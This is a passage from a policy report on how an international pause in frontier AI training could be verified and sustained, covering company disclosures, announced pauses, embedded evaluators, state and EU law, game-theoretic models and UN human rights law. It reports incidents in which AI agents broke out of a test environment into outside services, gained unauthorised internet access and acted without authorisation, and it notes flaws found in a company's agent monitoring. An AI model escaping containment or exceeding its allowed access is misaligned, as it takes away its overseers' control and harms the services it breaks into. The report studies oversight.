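| Training runs under way | A pause would stop these first | No regular list, only occasional announcements |
| Compute used | Shows whether a run exceeded a cap | No official totals for the leading closed models |
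| Models in internal use | They can help to build their successors | Some findings in risk reports |
| Research staff | Forbidden research needs people | Some lists of contributors, after release |
| Plans | Show what the company would do next | General goals and some launch dates |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the compute used to train a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps to itself) from the number of chips and the length of the run, and they seldom know either. Suppose they know only that a company used between 50,000 and 200,000 H100s for two to four months. At 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, the run could have taken anything from about 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training runs were capped at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they couldn't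 tell whether the company had exceeded the cap.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what companies publish. Its researchers score developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, and the latest edition covers 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

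Part of that fall occurred because the researchers set stricter requirements for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the four, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each, among the lowest scores in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below the 2024 level.

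Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one. They also found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into taking part.

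Even a perfect score would not confirm that a company had halted development, because the indicators mainly cover models already on the market. The company could still be training a much larger model that nobody outside knew about.

### How late the news arrived in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long outsiders may wait to hear about a company's internal work.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
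|---|---|---|
| Google's test breaches | May | September, when Google confirmed them |
| Access to a Medicare portal by an AI agent | June | September |
| OpenAI's restrictions on internal use of its frontier models | July | 18 August |
| Outside review of OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | 22 October |
| OpenAI's restart of frontier training | 1 October | 23 October |

The gaps range from about three weeks to about four months. A leading developer could complete a very large training run during a three-month delay.

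Some of the delay may come from the time it takes to find incidents, since a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But OpenAI already knew about the restrictions and the restart, because it decided on them itself. A company would also know about a new training run, since somebody has to approve the budget.

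### The pauses that companies announced

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

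OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. It applied only to the latest models intended for deployment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI then resumed some smaller training but kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code.

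Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its other training could continue.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

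The public heard about this pause around 25 September and about its end on 23 October. For 22 days after training resumed, twice as long as the pause itself, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought it was still on hold. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had said only that it would resume when confident in its additional safeguards. But under a treaty, the same delay would have left a rival state wrong for three weeks about whether training was under way. In 22 days, 10,000 H100s could do nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

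No outsider is known to have confirmed that any of this training stopped. Satellite images would not show whether it had, because a company that halts a reinforcement learning run can use the same chips to answer customers' requests. Two outside researchers were inside OpenAI for part of the summer to test how it monitors its agents. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the other was from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

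These pauses show that a company can stop part of its training at short notice and start again within days or weeks. They are weak evidence about a multilateral pause, because each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and neither had a reason to pretend it had stopped. Commercial pressure to resume early would give a company such a reason.

### Why companies keep quiet

Companies withhold some information for security reasons. Anthropic says some of its safety work could help malicious actors. During its September pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. If OpenAI had published the flaw before Brotli's developers released a fix, attackers would have known where to look.

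Companies that fear spying will also hesitate to describe their newest models to anyone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, for example, mentions the arrest of a person accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

These are good reasons to withhold model designs and unrepaired software flaws. They are less convincing for the start and end dates of a training run, since an attacker would learn little from them. The case for withholding total compute is somewhere in between, because competitors could use the figure to work out how much a company is spending and perhaps when its next model is due. But the company could give the figure to a regulator in confidence, without revealing it to competitors.

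### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. That access would also help enforce a pause, since employees know which runs are under way.

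Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders see work in progress. In October 2026 it gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on redactions in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

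Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

Within weeks, METR published a first result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what the parties to a pause would want to know. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. According to METR, much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

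An earlier exercise went more smoothly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. Companies can probably discuss an agent's bad behaviour without revealing how they train it, but it is harder to discuss the pace of their research without doing so. Two reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that companies will redact most heavily when the subject is the pace of their research, which is what a pause is meant to restrict.

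OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other three have more independent tasks:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use.
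- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match the employee-level access at Anthropic.

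METR's work on the largest RL run comes closest to what a verifier would need, because someone who can examine the run's checkpoints (saved copies of the model at different stages) could probably tell whether the run had stopped. But to confirm a halt, a verifier would also have to show that there is no other run, and an evaluator who sees one selected run can't do that. That would require the complete job logs and chip counts that Scher and Thiergart propose for data centers, and none of the announced tasks includes these.

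The terms for publishing evaluators' reports are still in dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over the reports, according to anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. Two precautions under discussion are having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

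The second precaution would protect secrets but make verification somewhat harder, because a verifier has to compare companies. It would also strain a small profession. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled answer to who should pay them.

### What governments require

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, in which the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and gives no clear instructions on how to carry out the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for auditors against retaliation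 by the companies. The accord's main weakness for enforcing a pause is that it does not require anyone to report a training run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They don't have to tell the public anything about the model until it is finished. State officials learn somewhat more, because developers must regularly send them summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. However, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so much of what happened in 2026 may not have qualified on that ground.

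New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which the other two states do not. An auditor can check a company's own account, but the audit covers unfinished models only if the auditor's task includes them. The audits would also come too late for a pause that started before 2028.

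European law goes furthest in requiring companies to disclose unfinished work. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in training. It may know this before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

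This comes close to a register of large training runs, but the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the European market. A company that planned to keep a model for internal use, or to sell it only elsewhere, could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. Such models would be the main concern during a pause, since anyone cheating has no reason to release one. The parties to a pause could close this gap by requiring notice of every training run above a set size, whatever the company intends to do with the model.

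Reporting requirements reveal only what companies honestly report, so employees are an important second source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law clearly protects an employee who talks to an independent researcher, and a secret training run that broke an international agreement might not be illegal under either.

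In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it had suspected of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this. One of them, Jasmine Wang, fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

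That fear would weaken embedded evaluation whoever is right about the dismissals, because evaluators often depend on staff to tell them what to look for. Apollo's evaluators may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though they can suggest names. If an employee tells them something they can't establish independently, they may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, the evaluators may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

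## Does a pause become harder to hold the longer it lasts?

A pause probably does become harder to hold over time if it stops only large training runs. Factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less compute. A government that cheated in the third year could then do it faster, and with less equipment, than one that cheated in the first. How quickly a pause weakens depends on which of these trends the agreement also stops. In one economic model, cooperation between two rival powers fails after about a year and a half. A group of researchers who want to modify the chips thinks a pause could last ten years or more.

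### What keeps AI development moving

People who doubt that a pause could last often talk about momentum, a word that covers chips on order, better methods, AI systems that help with research, and competition for money and customers. A pause would affect each of these differently.

AI chip designers already use nearly all of some essential supplies. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites figures showing that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which makes the processors themselves. To produce many more AI chips, manufacturers have to build new plants, which takes years, so plants ordered before a pause could open during it. Data centers take less time. Finke cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about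 four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site is 12 months.

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, though it is hard to say how much this speeds up progress. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The figure covers only code, and somebody still has to choose what research to test and judge the results. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. They see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will accelerate AI capabilities.

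A pause would leave existing AI systems in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if a company built a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could verify that the company had deleted every copy. If a pause starts later, a secret project could keep more capable AI systems to do its research.

Competition discourages any company from stopping first. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but one that slows down alone loses ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Some companies' policies account for this competition. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

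Anthropic had gone further than most by promising to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June it called for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown and argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less, according to an account by Fudan University in Shanghai. It is still willing to accept short delays, and in November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

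These pressures fall on a company that stops while its rivals continue. If everyone stopped, and believed that the others had too, no company would lose customers to a rival's newer model. The chips wouldn't have to sit idle either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. In an example from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and only 19% on serving customers, so it would have plenty to redirect. It is unknown whether customers would pay enough for existing models to cover the cost of the hardware. If they would not, investors would probably press harder each year for an end to the pause.

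### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

If methods keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will allow better and better models. After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. At a sixfold yearly rate, it would have taken 36 times as much.

| Years since the cap took effect | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can match, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
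|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The cap would at first rule out DeepSeek-R1, but a law-abiding developer could match that model after about 15 months at the slower rate or nine months at the faster rate.

The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate for better methods, but a lower cap is harder to enforce because fewer chips can exceed it. If the cap fell as fast as the methods improved, the number of H100s needed to exceed it within 90 days would drop from 320 to 36 after two years, or to nine at the faster rate of improvement. The draft's 16-chip allowance would also have to shrink.

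Looser caps have the same problem. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is now far above the breakdown point, which Otto and Koopmanschap put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A run with the same result would fall below that point after about three years if methods improved threefold a year, and after about two years if they improved sixfold.

Both rates are uncertain, and a pause would change them. The threefold estimate comes from a period when companies were spending heavily on research and could test their ideas in ever larger models. If the biggest gains appear only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a low cap would itself slow progress. A research ban that most people obeyed would slow it further. If progress fell to a quarter of its earlier speed, a five-year pause would bring about a fourfold improvement instead of a 243-fold one. But another jump like the Transformer would suddenly make the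 cap less restrictive.

Developers can also improve a model's results without training it further. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level results if its owner uses more compute to run it, for example by having it reason at length or by keeping the best of many attempts at a problem. A cap on training doesn't limit this, and countries with more chips can do more of it.

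### How long two rivals would keep cooperating

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to work out when two governments would stop finding a pause worthwhile. The paper tests Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Its results are illustrative and not forecasts, because some inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, and Gan chose most of the others.

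The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

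(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If diffusion is four times as fast, the result is about two, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader can respond effectively only until the follower catches up. This response window is 12 months if the follower resumes right away. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that resumes later has more chips to use. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of pause and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country has built a better model in the meantime.

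Gan then gives each government a payoff for every outcome. A government gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, it gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program, the cheater gets 1.0, as in a race. Compared with keeping the pause, cheating therefore gains 0.7 when it works and loses 1.5 when it fails, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%.

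Inspectors who have 12 months to find a violation can reach a 32% chance of finding it with modest effort. As that window shrinks, they have to work faster, which costs more. Each government will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is 1.5 (2.5 from cooperating minus 1.0 from racing). In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds this gain once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

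Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
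| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the model no longer applies and cooperation does not break down then. All of these dates come well before the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control behind them. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the paper's own scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it.

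Governments may also want more protection than Gan's standard gives them. If inspectors monitor just enough to make cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught in time. By Gan's formula, raising the chance of catching it in time to 90% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries are willing to pay for, even on the first day of the pause.

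Another assumption makes the model's results look more pessimistic. Gan treats even being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, cheating would not have given the follower a decisive advantage.

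The six-month lag at least has some outside support. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. This suggests copying matters a lot, as in Gan's model, but doesn't confirm the 81% figure. A follower that relied more on its own research would catch up sooner.

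### Building the pause into the chips

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that stopped training compute from growing would also stop the window from shrinking.

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed such an agreement in a working paper in early October 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They call it a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict some of the operations that training needs. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by three of the researchers (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday), argues that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors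 such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The most restrictive design builds the weights of one approved model into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an existing example, the Taalas HC1, and credits it with ten times the performance of a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. Few companies currently want a chip that can run only one model, because better models soon come out, but a pause would remove that drawback.

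The case for the proposal depends largely on how big a serious violation would have to be. In the Nautilus interview, Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, and says that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheat would have to take over that many chips and pretend for months to be using them for something else.

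That argument weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency improves at the estimated rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a model like Astra would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and two of today's chips could train it in the same four to six months. The run would still need 10,000 chips after a decade, and so remain large enough to find, only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year. The paper's main concern is models well beyond Astra. If a dangerous model needed ten times as many chips as Astra did, the limit would be about 58% a year, still far below the estimated rate. A hardwired pause could therefore last ten years only if it also slowed research a great deal. A shortage of training chips for experiments would help slow research, but Barnett found that many past innovations needed only a handful of chips, which suggests the shortage would not be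 enough.

Someone would also have to find the training chips that already exist. Fithian expects most of them to turn up in sales and tax records, since an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment has good reason to declare it. This is convincing for ordinary companies but much less so for a government, which controls its own records. A census that missed one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips would leave about 10,000 of them hidden. Mint itself warns that a pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Until the new chips replaced the old ones, inspectors would also have to use tools that are still in development to check that the old ones were not training anything.

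Production of new chips would be easier to control, at least at first. ASML depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss for its most advanced machines, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. But *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that some factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check what those factories were producing. Ten years would also give a determined state a long time to build its own supply chain. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of phone chip the controls were meant to block. Fithian replies that China is still far from making everything it needs. He also thinks neither country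 could secretly build a full supply chain if both countries' intelligence agencies were looking for one.

AI could still improve even if chips were perfectly restricted to inference. Their owners could give approved models more time to think, or use them to do AI research or write training data for a new model. A secret project with a few old chips could then use the results. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into proving that chips do only inference. She describes the alternative of checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

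Eichengreen and his co-authors assume that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped. They also argue that the two countries would be in a repeated game, where cheating may bring a quick gain but a larger loss later if the agreement collapses. Gan's model covers a single round, and Gan accepts that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could make cooperation harder.

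### How a pause ends

Most of these proposals expect development to resume eventually, and restarting is risky because capabilities could jump all at once. Suppose a two-year pause stops training but not chip production or research. If compute doubled every six months, developers would have 16 times as much by the end. If methods also improved threefold a year, the first large run after the pause could be equivalent to one 144 times the size of the last run before the pause. Developers might have got just as far without a pause, but they would have built several models in between and could have learned from the problems of each.

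People call this stock of unused chips a compute overhang. Whether it cancels the benefit of pausing depends on what safety researchers achieve in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause during a period of accelerating AI progress. A pause at the start of that period adds 0.028 to the cumulative risk during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, because developers know more about safety. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk. These figures assume that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster, the rush after a pause could do more harm than the model shows.

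Fear of a surge could also keep a pause going. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a longer pause leads to a bigger surge when it ends, so a society that expects this may keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. Supporters might welcome that, but a government that had agreed to a two-year pause would have a reason to leave.

Finke suggests raising the cap in steps, which would spread out the effect of the extra chips. The steps would do less to spread out the gains from better methods, because every developer could use two years of improvements in its first run, even under the old cap.

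A known end date creates another difficulty. Finke expects developers to spend the final months preparing to expand if they are confident that governments will not renew the agreement. They could build data centers, hire researchers and collect training data without breaking a cap on training. The parties could restrict these preparations too, but then inspectors would have more to check just as everyone became less willing to comply.

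Some countries may want to leave early, for example because a state outside the agreement is catching up. Finke recommends that they give four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest data center construction so far has taken. With a longer notice period, the outside state might catch up before members were free to respond. Four months is short for a treaty, since only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in one study had shorter notice periods.

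A hardwired pause would probably end more slowly. Data centers would be full of chips that can't train new models, and factories would need time to switch back to making chips that can, so there would be little spare hardware for a surge in training. The delay would give safety researchers and governments more time to watch the first new models, but it would also give a large head start to any country that had secretly kept its old chips.

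## What can UN human rights bodies do about AI development?

UN human rights bodies can investigate and criticise governments and explain what human rights law requires. They can't inspect an AI laboratory, order a company to stop training a model or punish a government that ignores them. They could still matter to a pause, because some lawyers argue that human rights law already obliges states to control AI that might kill on a huge scale.

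### What each body can do

The UN General Assembly elects 47 states to the Human Rights Council, which meets in Geneva. At its session of June and July 2026 the Council considered more than 60 reports and adopted 28 resolutions, 25 of them by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). These resolutions carry political weight but don't legally bind anyone. The Council works alongside committees, experts and officials with different powers:

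| Body or procedure | Whom it covers | What it can ask for | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | All UN members | Reports, debates, international inquiries | Force a state to admit investigators |
| Country reviews (the Universal Periodic Review) | All UN members, about every five years | A reply to each recommendation from other states | Make a state accept one |
| Independent experts | Any state, and sometimes companies | Answers to letters, invitations to visit | Compel an answer or enter uninvited |
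| Treaty committees | States that have ratified the treaty | Regular reports and, in some states, replies to individual complaints | Enforce their findings |
| High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) | Any state | Cooperation, information, permission to open a local office | Search premises or impose penalties |

The Council's strongest tool is an international inquiry. In the summer of 2026, for example, it adopted a text on its fact-finding mission's inquiry into alleged crimes around the Sudanese city of El Obeid, according to the UN Office at Geneva. Investigators can interview survivors and study satellite images from outside the country, but they could not use these methods to find out how much compute a training run used.

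Country reviews cover every UN member, including the United States and China. During a review, another government could recommend a cap on training runs, but the state under review could note the recommendation and take no action. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a UN member, so it is not reviewed.

The most relevant treaty committee is the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that is separate from the similarly named Human Rights Council. It monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has only signed it. Neither country allows individuals to complain to the committee.

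### Why companies are mostly out of reach

*Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) explains that human rights law binds states rather than companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, fill part of this gap. Under these principles, states should protect people from abuses by businesses, companies should avoid causing harm and address any they cause, and victims should have access to a remedy.

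The principles are not law, and a United Nations resolution on digital technologies only encourages states and technology companies to implement them. A company could assess its risks, publish the results and still train the largest model yet. Some of the UN's work on the subject also leaves out developers. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) devoted its report on AI to states and businesses that buy and use AI systems but don't develop them.

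Governments can turn the principles into binding national rules. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, wants national human rights institutions to press for mandatory checks in the "design, development, and deployment" of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. A law requiring these checks could make a company assess a model before training it, but enforcement would be up to the national government.

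### The argument that states must regulate

The fullest case for a legal duty comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue in roughly these steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody can say how likely this is, but the risk is not zero.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
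3. This duty covers threats that are foreseeable but not yet imminent, and a state can breach it before anyone dies.
4. If the harm could be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for waiting. Lawyers call this the precautionary principle.
5. States must therefore regulate AI that might pose such a threat.

States have a well-established duty to protect people from private companies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Other authorities extend a state's responsibility to people abroad who are endangered by activities on its territory. On that view, the American government would have a duty to protect anyone in the world whom an American AI model might kill.

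China has not ratified the covenant, but the argument does not depend on ratification. Druzin and colleagues regard the right to life as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. But states can agree that the right exists and still disagree about how much a government must do about a remote danger from a new technology.

It is less clear that extinction by AI is foreseeable in the legal sense. The Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life, its official interpretation of that right, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the committee considered a danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. It found breaches of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained. A government could similarly argue that it still has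 time to act on AI.

The European cases mostly concern familiar hazards. In one, gas exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul after an expert report had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, and it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown they were in imminent danger. The breakouts by AI agents in 2026 make it easier to argue that developers could lose control of a model, but nothing that has happened so far has come close to causing extinction.

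The weakest step in the argument is probably its use of the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of environmental law, and the Human Rights Committee endorsed it only for environmental threats. Druzin and colleagues point out that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it, and that its original purpose was to protect people. But they acknowledge opposing authorities. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite no ruling that applies the principle to AI.

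### Would a duty to regulate be a duty to pause?

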